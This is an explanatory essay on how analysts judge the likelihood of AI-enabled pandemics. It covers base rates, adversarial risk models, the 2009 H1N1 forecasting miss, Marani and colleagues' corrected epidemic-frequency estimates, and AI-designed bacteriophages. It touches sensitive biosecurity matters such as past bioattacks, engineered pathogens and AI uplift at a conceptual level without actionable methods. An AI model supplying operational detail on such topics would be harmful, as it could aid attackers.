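# How analysts judge AI-enabled pandemic threats that have no precedent

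## What it means to anticipate a pandemic

A pandemic is an epidemic that spreads quickly across the world, usually because a new pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other agent of disease) meets populations with little or no immunity to it. The 1918 influenza, one of the worst on record, killed 50 to 100 million people, according to *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Governments try to anticipate the next pandemic, and most of what they know about the odds comes from natural outbreaks. In the 2020s, people also began to worry that artificial intelligence could help someone start a pandemic, on purpose or by accident. Nobody has recorded such a case, so analysts must judge the likelihood from other evidence, and they disagree about how much that evidence can show.

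### Where outbreaks come from

Specialists sort outbreaks by origin into natural, accidental and deliberate. A natural pandemic starts when a pathogen reaches people without human design or laboratory involvement, often from an animal. A human-caused epidemic starts with a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. 80,000 Hours lists examples of both. In 1979 an apparent Soviet weapons laboratory accidentally released anthrax spores that killed about 60 people in a nearby town. In 1984 followers of the Rajneesh movement put *Salmonella* on salad bars in Oregon and infected more than 750 people. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American news outlets and senators, killing five people. None of these became a pandemic. The closest event to a human-caused pandemic may be the 1977 influenza, whose virus was so similar to a 1950 strain that a faulty vaccine trial is a likely source. An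 AI-enabled threat is a human-caused biological threat that AI makes more likely, faster or worse.

*The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety* describes a division of work by origin, in which public health deals with natural disease, laboratory biosafety with accidents, and biosecurity and disarmament with deliberate release. People trained in one field may not think about the threats the others handle. In the interviews behind *Four moral models of global health security*, nobody denied that accidents and attacks belong to the subject, but some people who worked on natural outbreaks never considered them.

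Investigators also cannot always tell afterwards which kind of outbreak occurred. In 2021 a joint study by the World Health Organization (WHO) and China judged it likely to very likely that the Covid-19 virus had reached people through an intermediate animal host, and extremely unlikely that it had come from a laboratory. Scientists and officials gave the report a mixed reception. So even the record of natural pandemics, the strongest evidence available, includes cases that some people might classify differently.

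### Four things one can anticipate

Someone who claims to have foreseen a pandemic may have predicted that one would come, how often pandemics occur, which pathogen would cause the next one, or how it would unfold. A forecaster can correctly predict that a pandemic will come but be wrong about the pathogen.

Planners at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were sure enough of an influenza pandemic to publish a strategy for one in 2007, but the pandemic that came in 2009 differed from the one they expected. *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (Qualls, Levitt and colleagues, 2017) describes their expectations. They assumed that the pandemic would be severe, and their main candidate was H5N1, a bird flu that had re-emerged in Asian poultry in 2003. They thought it would probably start overseas, which would give the United States time to deploy its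 stockpiled H5N1 vaccine. An H1N1 virus caused the 2009 pandemic. It seems to have emerged in Mexico and was first detected in two people in California. The pandemic was milder than the planners had assumed, and severe illness was more common among children and young adults than among the old.

Before the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, specialists had been watching Asia. Seven years later, in *Origins of the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic in swine in Mexico*, Mena, Nelson and colleagues (2016) used 58 new virus genomes from Mexican pigs to establish that the strain had evolved in central Mexico, "a region not considered a pandemic risk".

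Having a sample of the virus also did not show analysts how the pandemic would unfold. Deaths were overrepresented in the earliest case reports, which made the disease look more severe than it was. On 1 May 2009, the CDC advised communities with confirmed cases to consider closing schools. On 5 May, with better data, it said schools could stay open.

Global health planners also expect a pandemic without knowing which pathogen will cause it. In a 2024 announcement from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which works on vaccines against epidemic diseases, the head of WHO called the next pandemic "a matter of when, not if". The announcement accompanied a review in which more than 200 scientists worked through 1,652 pathogens because nobody could say which of them to worry about. They compared the search to looking for lost keys at night, with only the well-studied pathogens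 under the streetlight. WHO also keeps a shorter list of diseases for urgent research, but its *Prioritizing diseases for research and development in emergency contexts* warns that the list is not a forecast of the most likely causes. One entry is "Disease X", a placeholder for a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease. In a 2018 *Nature* passage reproduced in KFF's *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance*, Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen, three virologists and evolutionary biologists, wrote that no amount of DNA sequencing can tell us when or where the next outbreak will appear.

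Knowing that a pandemic will come is very useful even without knowing which pathogen will cause it, provided the preparations do not depend on guessing the pathogen, as an H5N1 vaccine does. Broad defence means protection that works against many pathogens. Hand washing is one example, since it does not require anyone to predict the pathogen. In a randomised trial in 60 Cairo primary schools during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, washing hands twice a day cut confirmed influenza by 47%.

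### Base rates

Analysts can start estimating the chance of a pandemic from its base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in the past. In its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), England's public health protection body, counts four influenza pandemics in the last 100 years. If influenza pandemics occur independently at a steady rate of four a century, the chance of at least one in any five years is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%.

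That estimate is uncertain because it rests on only four events. A standard 95% interval runs from about one to about ten pandemics a century, which puts the five-year chance anywhere between 5% and 40%. The estimate also depends on which events an analyst counts. The usual four are the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Including 1977 makes five, though that one may not have had a natural origin. Even so, the historical count makes a five-year estimate of one in a million, or of 95%, hard to justify.

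Counting past events helps much less with deliberate attacks. In the news site Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in all of history, compared with a huge sample of successful and failed cyberattacks. She said this makes it hard to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else has held attackers back. Counts of deliberate attacks also become outdated sooner. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials judge natural hazards and accidents over five years but malicious threats over only two, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. For AI-enabled pandemics, the count is zero over a few years, which is consistent with almost any rate that anyone has proposed.

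### Possible, plausible, probable

Without past cases to count, much of the argument depends on words that people use as if they were interchangeable, such as "possible" and "probable." An event is possible if nothing known rules it out, and many frightening events meet that standard. Probability runs from 0 to 1, and in ordinary speech "probable" means more likely than not.

The word "plausible" is ambiguous. *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* (Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage, 2022) reviews how risk analysts use it and concludes that it mixes two judgements, how likely something is and how good the knowledge behind that estimate is. The paper recommends stating the two separately, with a range for the probability and a rating for the knowledge. UKHSA analysts do something similar when they score each risk's likelihood from 1 to 5 and then mark how confident they are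 in the score.

The UK government has used a single national security risk assessment for both natural and malicious events. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk could generally enter the assessment by either of two routes. There had to be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year, or credible evidence that potential attackers had the intent and the capability and that the country was vulnerable. An AI-enabled attack would have to enter largely by the second route, which requires no probability, because there is no record from which to calculate one. It would then be listed with floods and heatwaves, whose odds rest on decades of measurement. An AI-assisted laboratory accident would fit neither route well, since it has no record and no attacker.

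The reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible case that a government picks to plan against, is another source of confusion. In the 2026 register's pandemic scenario, half the British population falls ill, and officials put its likelihood at 5–25% over five years. (That range is not directly comparable with the 18% above, which covers only influenza pandemics, but of any severity.) UKHSA stresses that such scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely to happen. It also declined to score Disease X, because it did not think its method suited "an entirely hypothetical threat". It expects, but does not guarantee, that a real Disease X would resemble one of the scenarios it did write. An engineered pathogen may not resemble any of them.

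### Imagining too little and too much

Analysts can make two opposite errors. Underimagining is leaving a real possibility out of an assessment, or giving it too little weight because it is unfamiliar. A family that has never seen its street flood may buy a house there without checking the flood map, although some 6.3 million properties in England are at risk. Before 2020, many governments' plans similarly left out a coronavirus pandemic or gave it too little weight. Overimagining is giving a possibility too much weight because it can be pictured in detail, as when a swimmer who has just watched a shark film stays out of a calm sea. The same person can make both errors, since that swimmer may never ask about currents, which drown far more people than sharks kill.

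Judging these errors by what happened next is often a mistake. H5N1 did not cause the 2009 pandemic, but that does not show that CDC had overimagined it, because a danger with a one in five chance of occurring fails to occur four times in five. The planners' neglect of Mexican pigs is easier to call underimagining, because it was a gap in what people had examined. With AI-enabled threats there is no outcome to compare against, so each camp in the dispute can accuse the other of the opposite error.

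### The two kinds of AI

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on text to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. A biological design tool is a specialised AI system trained on biological data to predict or propose biological molecules or sequences. It usually produces something like the shape of a protein or a design for a new one. Researchers used such tools during the Covid-19 pandemic to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023–2024 as in the four years before.

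The usual way of telling the dangers apart comes from Sandbrink (2023), then at Oxford, who coined the term "biological design tool" in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. Language models, on this account, widen who could do harm, by making existing knowledge easier to reach and use. Design tools widen what could be done, because they raise the ceiling on what already skilled people can make. Sandbrink set out the combinations in a grid, on the assumption that nobody puts safeguards in place:

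| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Without design tools** | Few actors can cause large-scale harm | More people can reach existing capabilities |
| **With design tools** | The ceiling of capabilities rises | More people can reach the higher ceiling |

The grid describes what might happen, and Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative". Some of the evidence has since become stronger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts under an international mandate, describes a biological model that generated a substantially modified virus from scratch. The virus infects bacteria, not people. The result shows that such a design is possible, but not how likely anyone is to cause a pandemic.

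The two kinds of AI are also becoming harder to separate. In early 2026 a Transformer reporter with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein shapes, and could make little of the results. Chat interfaces make such tools easier to use, and AI agents can now operate them. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much difference this makes. They also report a continuing debate over whether AI mainly helps people who already have expertise or brings in novices. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about people with expertise, although the popular picture is of a malicious amateur using a chatbot.

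### What analysts have to go on

No AI-enabled pandemic has occurred, so analysts draw on several kinds of indirect evidence. Some use theory to argue about whether a person's plans are harder to foresee than a virus's mutations. Others study the history of natural pandemics and of earlier warnings about biological attack. Psychologists contribute experiments that measure how imagining an event affects how likely people think it is.

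Researchers also gather estimates through expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for probabilities when data are scarce. They often put the same questions to superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions. The answers can differ by orders of magnitude.

The newest evidence comes from tests of people and models that aim to estimate uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. Researchers are particularly interested in whether a model can supply tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, because that would remove a barrier that textbooks leave in place. A realistic trial of weapon-making could break the law, and its results could be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Researchers therefore mostly measure performance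 on harmless tasks, and have to argue that these resemble the dangerous ones.

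## The theoretical case that human-made threats are harder to foresee

The theoretical argument that human-caused epidemics are harder to foresee than natural ones has four premises. First, analysts can estimate base rates from natural outbreaks but hardly at all from attacks. Second, an adversary reacts to defences, unlike nature. Third, a designer can skip the small steps by which evolution works. Fourth, AI changes the conditions that produced the historical record, which makes that record a less reliable guide. People can accept some of these premises and reject others. They also do not all apply to the same threats, since a laboratory accident, for instance, involves no adversary.

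### Attacks leave little to count

Balicer, in *Introduction to Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, lists what an analyst would need to quantify the risk: the intent of possible attackers, their technical ability, the properties of the agents they might use, the characteristics of the targets, and how often each kind of attack happens. Analysts have at least some data on agents and targets, but very little on intent and frequency, because there have been so few attacks.

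A nearly empty record still provides some evidence about how often deliberate pandemics happen. Suppose nobody has deliberately started a pandemic in the last 80 years. If deliberate pandemics happened as often as influenza pandemics, about four times a century, the chance of seeing none in 80 years would be e^(−3.2), or about 4%. They are very probably rarer than that. But the chance of seeing none is 45% at a rate of one a century, and 99% at a rate of one in 10,000 years. The empty record therefore favours the lower of these two rates by only about two to one, although they differ by a factor of 100.

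The public record may also be incomplete. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that governments keep the best data on attempted attacks secret. According to Moulange, Jeff Alstott, formerly of the research organisation RAND, told a US Senate committee that the classified record contains evidence of a desire to use biological weapons strategically. Outsiders cannot check how strong that evidence is.

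Governments have tried to fill the gap by asking experts. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. According to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), dozens of specialists in biological weapons gave probabilities for the steps of an attack, computer models estimated the consequences, and DHS used the results to rank 28 agents, 27 of them natural and one engineered.

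Some risk analysts think this is a good substitute for a base rate. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, argue that a probability always expresses a degree of belief, whether or not there are past events to count. Bennett had managed the DHS assessment, so the paper was partly a defence of his own work, but it includes a good example of what happens when analysts avoid numbers. In 1951 US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write this, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but State Department staff had understood much lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

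Ezell and colleagues also suggest asking experts to compare attacks, since it is easier to say which of two is likelier than to give the probability of either. Such comparisons help a government choose between two defences against terrorism, but not much with deciding whether bioterrorism as a whole deserves more attention than influenza, because that requires an estimate of its absolute probability.

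A numerical probability is clearer than a phrase like "serious possibility", but it may be just as wrong. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that experts disagree and that nobody can reproduce their estimates independently. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political forecasts as evidence that experts predict what nations and leaders will do slightly worse than random guessing would. This now looks too harsh, since Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments identified "superforecasters" who do much better than chance. But Tetlock could identify them only by comparing their forecasts with what happened, and there are no outcomes to compare for deliberate pandemics.

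### Adversaries react to defences

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, modelled how a defender should divide a limited budget among many sites. The best policy against a chance event, such as a storm, is to concentrate the money on the priority sites where it has the most effect. An adversary will look for the most vulnerable sites, so the best policy is then to spread the money in a way that reduces the possible damage at those sites. The common practice of dividing the money proportionally among sites is not the best policy in either case. The model assumes that each extra dollar reduces damage by the same amount, which may not be true of real defences.

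Brown and Cox go further and argue that an analyst's estimate of an attack's likelihood can change that likelihood. Weather forecasts do not have this effect on the weather. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail, and carries out the third. The two attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. A different attacker, unsure what would work, might choose the attack at the top of the list. In that case any ranking would come true, even a random one.

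Keeping the analysis secret would solve that problem, but Brown and Cox have another example in which secrecy does not help. An attacker can carry out one of two plans, A or B. Both sides believe that A has a 30% chance of succeeding and B a 60% chance, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which would cut the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker has nothing else to go on, they will choose B, and the defender should protect heavily against B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that they discover it would not, and then they switch to A. The defender's expected savings in lives are:

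| | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker can check plan B first |
|---|---|---|
| **Protect heavily against B** | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| **Protect lightly against both** | 480,000 | 576,000 |

The defender's experts have estimated the odds of success correctly, but they still misjudge the threat because the attacker will act on information they lack. Brown and Cox conclude that defenders should hedge against what attackers might know.

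Probabilities are still useful. In the example, a defender who thinks it at least 63% likely that the attacker can check plan B should protect against both plans, and otherwise should concentrate on B. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can build such models, and object mainly to leaving out what the attacker will know. In their example, the attacker's knowledge can also help the defender, because an attacker who can check both plans will find 28% of the time that neither would work, and may then give up.

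Gerald Brown had already made this criticism of the DHS assessment as a member of the committee that wrote the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The assessment used an event tree, a branching diagram of the possible events between a terrorist's decision to attack and the final toll. At each branch, experts gave the probability that terrorists would pick a certain target or pathogen, much as an engineer gives the probability that a valve will fail. The committee thought the analysis should derive the attacker's choices from a model of what the attacker wants instead of using guesses as inputs. Parnell, the committee's chair, and four other members wrote that the method was inadequate and that DHS should not base future assessments on it.

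Parnell and colleagues illustrate the problem with the attacks of 11 September 2001, arguing that experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its using aeroplanes, and that multiplying these by the deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weak because an event tree adds up many scenarios, and their total can be large even when each one is improbable. The objection that event trees leave out the adversary is stronger, because adding up the branches does not account for attackers who switch branches when the defences change.

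In a long rebuttal of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities, and that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had defended this as possible. DHS also objected to the committee's alternative, a model in which attackers always choose whatever does the most harm. It argued that such a model turns into worst-case planning because it assumes that attackers know which choices do the most harm. The US government could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack after a decade of building models, and DHS doubted that terrorists would do better. The relevant measure is the harm that attackers expect to do, and there are hardly any data on that either.

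Ezell and colleagues propose a compromise in which analysts estimate the probabilities for a given set of defences, then estimate them again when the defences change. They acknowledge that it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, so they would show decision-makers both the old and new estimates. In a later exchange, Brown and Cox replied that asking analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be worse than useless if the terrorists know things that the analysts do not.

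They supported this with a made-up record of some 2,000 attacks. In it, type B attacks succeed more often than type A for both elite attackers (91% against 50%) and ordinary ones (10% against 5%). But A looks more dangerous because its overall success rate is 46%, against 11% for B. This is because elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary attackers most of the B attacks. A defender who strengthens the defences against A may push elite attackers into B and nearly double their success rate. So even a long record of attacks could mislead an analyst who did not know who had carried out each one.

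An attacker can react to a planned defence before anyone puts it in place, while natural pathogens adapt only to defences already in use. Influenza viruses evolve to escape the immunity that vaccines give people, and bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but laboratories can track these changes by collecting samples.

There is also an argument that attackers are easier to predict than nature. Very few people want to cause mass death with a disease, those who do may copy earlier attackers, and they need a plan they can carry out with their money and skills, whereas a virus can cross into people from countless animals without anyone intending it. Moulange agrees that intent is rare but adds that it is not absent. The DHS rebuttal supports the idea that attackers are practical people with limited knowledge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism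 Risk Assessment* (2008) makes the related criticism that such assessments have historically focused on vulnerabilities and worst cases and paid little attention to real adversaries. It is harder to establish whether attackers imitate one another, because a couple of dozen cases are too few to show much of a pattern.

If this argument is right, it is most useful for predicting ordinary attacks. Most past biological attacks were small and used familiar agents, so the next one will probably be similar. But a deliberate pandemic would be the work of an unusual attacker, whose behaviour is hard to predict from that of typical attackers. The attacker might be a state rather than a small group. Moulange notes that the Soviet weapons programme very likely produced transmissible viruses in large quantities. A government that faces a handful of potential attackers also can't rely on averages, as an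 insurer with a million customers can when it predicts roughly how many houses will burn down.

A government can also choose defences that an attacker cannot easily avoid. Brown and Cox recommend making infrastructure more resilient instead of guessing where the next attack will come. Broad defences against disease are also hard for an attacker to avoid. Zhuang and Bier (2007) caution that all-hazards planning, which is meant to find protections that work in every kind of emergency, does not explicitly account for how terrorists will respond and tends to favour emergency response over prevention.

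### Whether design can outdo evolution

People who think the danger of engineered pathogens is exaggerated sometimes say that nature is the worst bioterrorist. Vast numbers of viruses have evolved in vast numbers of hosts, and a laboratory can test only a tiny fraction as many.

Evolutionary biologists add a theoretical reason, the trade-off between lethality and spread. How many people a patient infects depends on how many they infect each day and how long they remain infectious. A disease that kills quickly shortens that period, so natural selection often favours strains of middling severity. The textbook example is the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits. At first it killed nearly every rabbit it infected, but within a few years milder strains became common.

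The same example shows the limits of the argument. The trade-off describes what selection favours over many generations, and in many areas most of the rabbits were dead by the time the milder strains had spread. The trade-off is also loose, since smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected and still spread for centuries. So the theory gives some reason to expect a very lethal disease to become less lethal over time, but it does not limit the harm a single outbreak can do.

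Moulange rejects the saying about nature. "We can do worse than nature," he told 80,000 Hours, and he compared biology with materials science, in which engineers have made many things stronger than anything found in nature. The comparison is only partly fair, because engineers can break many samples of a new alloy until they get it right. A pathogen has to do many things at once inside a human body and then spread to another person, and nobody can openly test whether it does.

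The most discussed evidence on this question is a set of bacteriophages, or phages (viruses that infect only bacteria), that AI helped to design. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer with some academic background in phages, explains that the September 2025 preprint and the August 2026 article in *Science* report the same work, so they count as one advance. The modified virus in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* very probably comes from the same experiment too.

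King, Driscoll and colleagues report in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that they are the first to design complete phage genomes with this kind of AI. They started from ΦX174, a natural phage that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the researchers chose nearly 300 designs from thousands of candidates and built 285 of them, of which 16 (about 6%) produced working phages. Some of the 16 killed bacteria better than ΦX174 in direct competition, and a mixture of them worked against bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174.

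The result shows that AI can design a whole viral genome that works, and that a designed virus can outperform the natural virus it was modeled on in at least one respect. Moulange is right on that narrow point, and he describes the result as going beyond nature in a "very narrow subdomain of biology".

It is less clear how far the designs went beyond nature. Moulange recalls that the most unusual one differed by about 7% from any known phage. For comparison, the virus that causes Covid-19, which nobody designed, differed by about 4% from its closest known relative when the pandemic began. Biologists have sampled only a small part of the world's phages, so a design that matches no known phage may still exist in nature. eukaryote compares the AI to a language model that has studied many copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner* and, given the opening line, produces another poem about a man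 who kills an albatross. However, King and colleagues found that one of their phages packs its DNA with a protein from a distant evolutionary relative, which is a bigger change than swapping a few letters of genetic code.

Evolution can also make big changes. Two influenza viruses that infect the same animal can exchange whole segments of their genomes, and the 2009 pandemic virus arose through such exchanges in pigs. The premise that evolution moves only in small steps is therefore too strong. A safer claim is that evolution can keep only changes that work at every stage, whereas a designer can combine several changes that would each fail alone.

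Biologists have drawn different conclusions from the phages. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch*, Víctor de Lorenzo draws the broadest one, that the study demonstrates natural evolution has explored only a small fraction of the genomes that could work. He may well be right, but 16 phages modelled on one natural virus cannot show how large the unexplored part is. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University, was more struck by the low yield. He thinks the risk is lower than with ordinary language models because researchers still had to test the designs one by one in the laboratory. He also doubts that the yield will improve dramatically, because the data for training genome models are limited. The history of AI gives some reason to be wary of such forecasts about a young technology.

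None of this is evidence about human disease. The researchers measured how well phages kill bacteria in a laboratory, with no antibodies to fight an infection and no people to spread it. Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* reports on a commentary in which Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University note that the researchers deliberately left viruses that infect and kill humans out of the training data. Inglesby and Hanke worry about where the technology may lead, and call for stronger oversight. Their worry is reasonable, but it relies on extrapolating from phages to much more complicated viruses and hosts.

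Analysts might still foresee a designed pathogen, even one worse than any natural one. The phage designers needed a natural virus as a template, and if a designer starts from a known pathogen, analysts have fewer families to watch. A new design would be a bigger problem for defences that depend on recognising particular agents. The 2006 DHS assessment included only one engineered agent among its 28, so an analyst working from that list could have said little about anything new.

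### How much the old record still counts

The last premise is that AI has changed the conditions under which past attackers failed, so their failures are no longer a good guide to future attacks. People were making the same argument about biotechnology in general before large language models existed. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006) declined to list future threats because technology was changing too fast for any committee to make a formal risk assessment. Two years later, the National Research Council's committee on the DHS assessment wrote that bioengineering was already available to "small terrorist groups and even to deranged individuals".

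No deliberate pandemic has occurred in the eighteen years since then, but this is only weak evidence against the argument. If the rate had risen to one deliberate pandemic a century in 2008, there would still have been an 84% chance of seeing none by 2026. Sceptics can reasonably ask, however, why the same argument should be more convincing now.

The rate of successful attacks is the number of serious attempts each year multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. If, for illustration, there is one serious attempt every ten years and 1% succeed, there will be an average of one success every 1,000 years. If AI raises the chance of success to 5%, the average becomes one every 200 years. The old record still supplies the number of attempts in this example. But if a record contains no successes, analysts cannot tell from it whether attackers have lacked the will or the ability, and AI matters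 much more if they have lacked the ability.

Moulange thinks a lack of ability has been part of what held attackers back. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to develop biological weapons, and both made what he calls "stupid mistakes". He says AI could help someone avoid some of those mistakes today. This is plausible for factual errors, which a good adviser can correct, but less obvious for failures of tacit knowledge, money or organisation. An attacker who avoided the past mistakes might also have failed at the next step.

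AI could also raise or lower the number of attempts. Some people who thought an attack was beyond them might try one if it seemed easier. Others might abandon their plan after getting an accurate assessment of it, like the attacker in Brown and Cox's example who discovers that neither plan would work. Defenders have AI too, and the makers of the phages hope to use them against drug-resistant bacteria. Showing that the old record is no longer a reliable guide therefore justifies more uncertainty, but not any particular higher estimate. Still, if the old rate was close to zero, it has much more room to rise than to fall.

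Natural base rates also go out of date, but mostly over decades. People travel more than they did in 1918, keep far more pigs and poultry, and have better vaccines. New AI models, by contrast, come out every few months. That is a good reason to judge malicious threats over a shorter period than natural hazards, as British officials do.

### Which premises survive

The premise about base rates holds up best. Analysts have no good way to count deliberate pandemics, and using expert judgement instead gives them no way to check their estimates. The premise about adversaries also holds up for deliberate attacks, though not for accidents, but it bears more on how to spend money on defence than on whether anyone can foresee an attack. Most attackers may be fairly predictable, but that is least reassuring about the few who could cause a pandemic.

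The other two arguments hold only in weaker forms. Design can go beyond nature in at least one simple case, but the evidence covers only viruses that infect bacteria. Evolution is also not confined to small steps. AI is a good reason to trust the historical record less and revise estimates more often, but it does not by itself show how much the danger has grown.

There is therefore a strong theoretical case that the frequency of human-caused pandemics is harder to estimate than that of natural ones. The case is weaker for predicting which pathogen will cause the next pandemic or how it will unfold, because people are not good at foreseeing those things with natural pandemics either, as the 2009 influenza pandemic showed.

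## How well natural pandemics have been anticipated

Natural pandemics can be easier to foresee than human-made ones only if people can foresee natural ones reasonably well. The long record of past epidemics lets analysts estimate how often pandemics of a given severity occur, although less precisely than the published figures suggest. The record has been far less useful for predicting which pathogen will cause the next pandemic.

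### Turning old epidemics into probabilities

The simplest way to estimate the chance of a pandemic is to count past ones. When Matt Hancock became the UK's health secretary in 2018, officials told him that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% in any year, "based on 3 pandemics in the 20th century", according to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The same sentence of the briefing gave a reasonable worst case of 750,000 British deaths. The 3% covered mild pandemics too, and the worst of the three, in 1918, killed about 228,000 people in Britain. But a busy minister could easily have read the sentence as a 3% chance each year of 750,000 deaths.

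Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, took severity into account by using 395 epidemics of all sizes that occurred between 1600 and 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and drugs ended many later epidemics, and they wanted to know how diseases behave without effective treatment. They also left out diseases that are still spreading, such as HIV/AIDS and Covid-19.

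They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. The 1918 influenza, which they assumed killed 32 million people, had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people per year. The yearly probability of an epidemic that intense depends on how many epidemics start in a year and what share of them become that intense.

To estimate the share, Marani and colleagues fitted a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to the 182 epidemics with known death tolls. Among severe epidemics, the share exceeding an intensity *i* falls roughly in proportion to *i*^(−0.71), so epidemics ten times as intense are only about five times as rare. Extreme human heights become rare much faster, since a small share of adults are over two metres tall and none are over four.

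On this curve, roughly one epidemic in 290 is as intense as the 1918 influenza. The paper's results imply that a new epidemic began about once every three years between 2000 and 2019, so one as intense as 1918 should now occur about once in 880 years. Epidemics were about five times as frequent around 1918, so the same calculation gives once in 181 years for that period. If new diseases emerge three times as often as now, which Marani and colleagues think environmental change could cause, the figure would be once in 292 years.

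### How far to trust the estimates

These are corrected figures. The version Marani and colleagues published in 2021 made severe epidemics look more than twice as frequent. The journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) nineteen months later.

| Estimate for the present day | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic as intense as 1918 | Once in 400 years | Once in about 880 years |
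| Epidemic as intense as Covid-19 | Once in 59 years | Once in 129 years |
| Epidemic as intense as Covid-19 might have been without countermeasures | Once in 209 years | Once in 523 years |
| Chance of an uncontrolled Covid-19 in a 100-year lifetime | 38% | 17% |
| The same chance if new diseases emerge three times as often | 76% | 44% |

The original paper gave a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years for an epidemic as intense as 1918, and the corrected estimate is far outside it. The researchers calculated the interval by randomly changing each historical death toll by up to 50% and refitting the curve. That allows for inaccurate records, but not for mistakes in the calculation or a poor choice of method. A more conventional method, which assumes that epidemics have always been equally frequent, gives 235 years.

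The data on the oldest epidemics are weak because few people kept records. The death toll is unknown for 105 of the 395 epidemics, and the researchers assumed from historical accounts that it was small. They also chose to count overlapping outbreaks of the same disease, such as several European plagues, as one epidemic. They argue that poor early records hardly affect their present-day estimates, because these use the number of epidemics since 2000. But the estimates also use the curve, which is based entirely on epidemics before 1946. In 1918 doctors had no antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that killed many influenza patients, so a similar virus might be less deadly today.

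The largest epidemics are a different problem because there are so few of them. Estimates of the 1918 death toll run from 20 million to 100 million. If it was 50 million, the figure Hallett uses, the same curve implies that such an event happens once every 1,200 years on average. For anything larger than the 1918 pandemic, there is nothing to check the curve against. In a conference abstract from early 2021, Marani and colleagues extended an uncorrected version of the curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity, and estimated that one should happen at least every 12,000 years on average. Such a pandemic would be almost 90 times as intense as anything in their data, so the estimate is closer to speculation than to measurement.

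### Britain's influenza plan

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the UK was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Hallett concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its risk assessments contained two scenarios for infectious disease: an influenza pandemic and a much smaller outbreak of another new disease.

| Year of assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other emerging disease |
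|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 ill |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 101–1,000 deaths, 2,000–10,000 ill |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 ill |

By June 2023, the UK had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19. That is over a thousand times the number in the 2019 scenario for a new disease, and a little over a quarter of the number in the influenza scenario.

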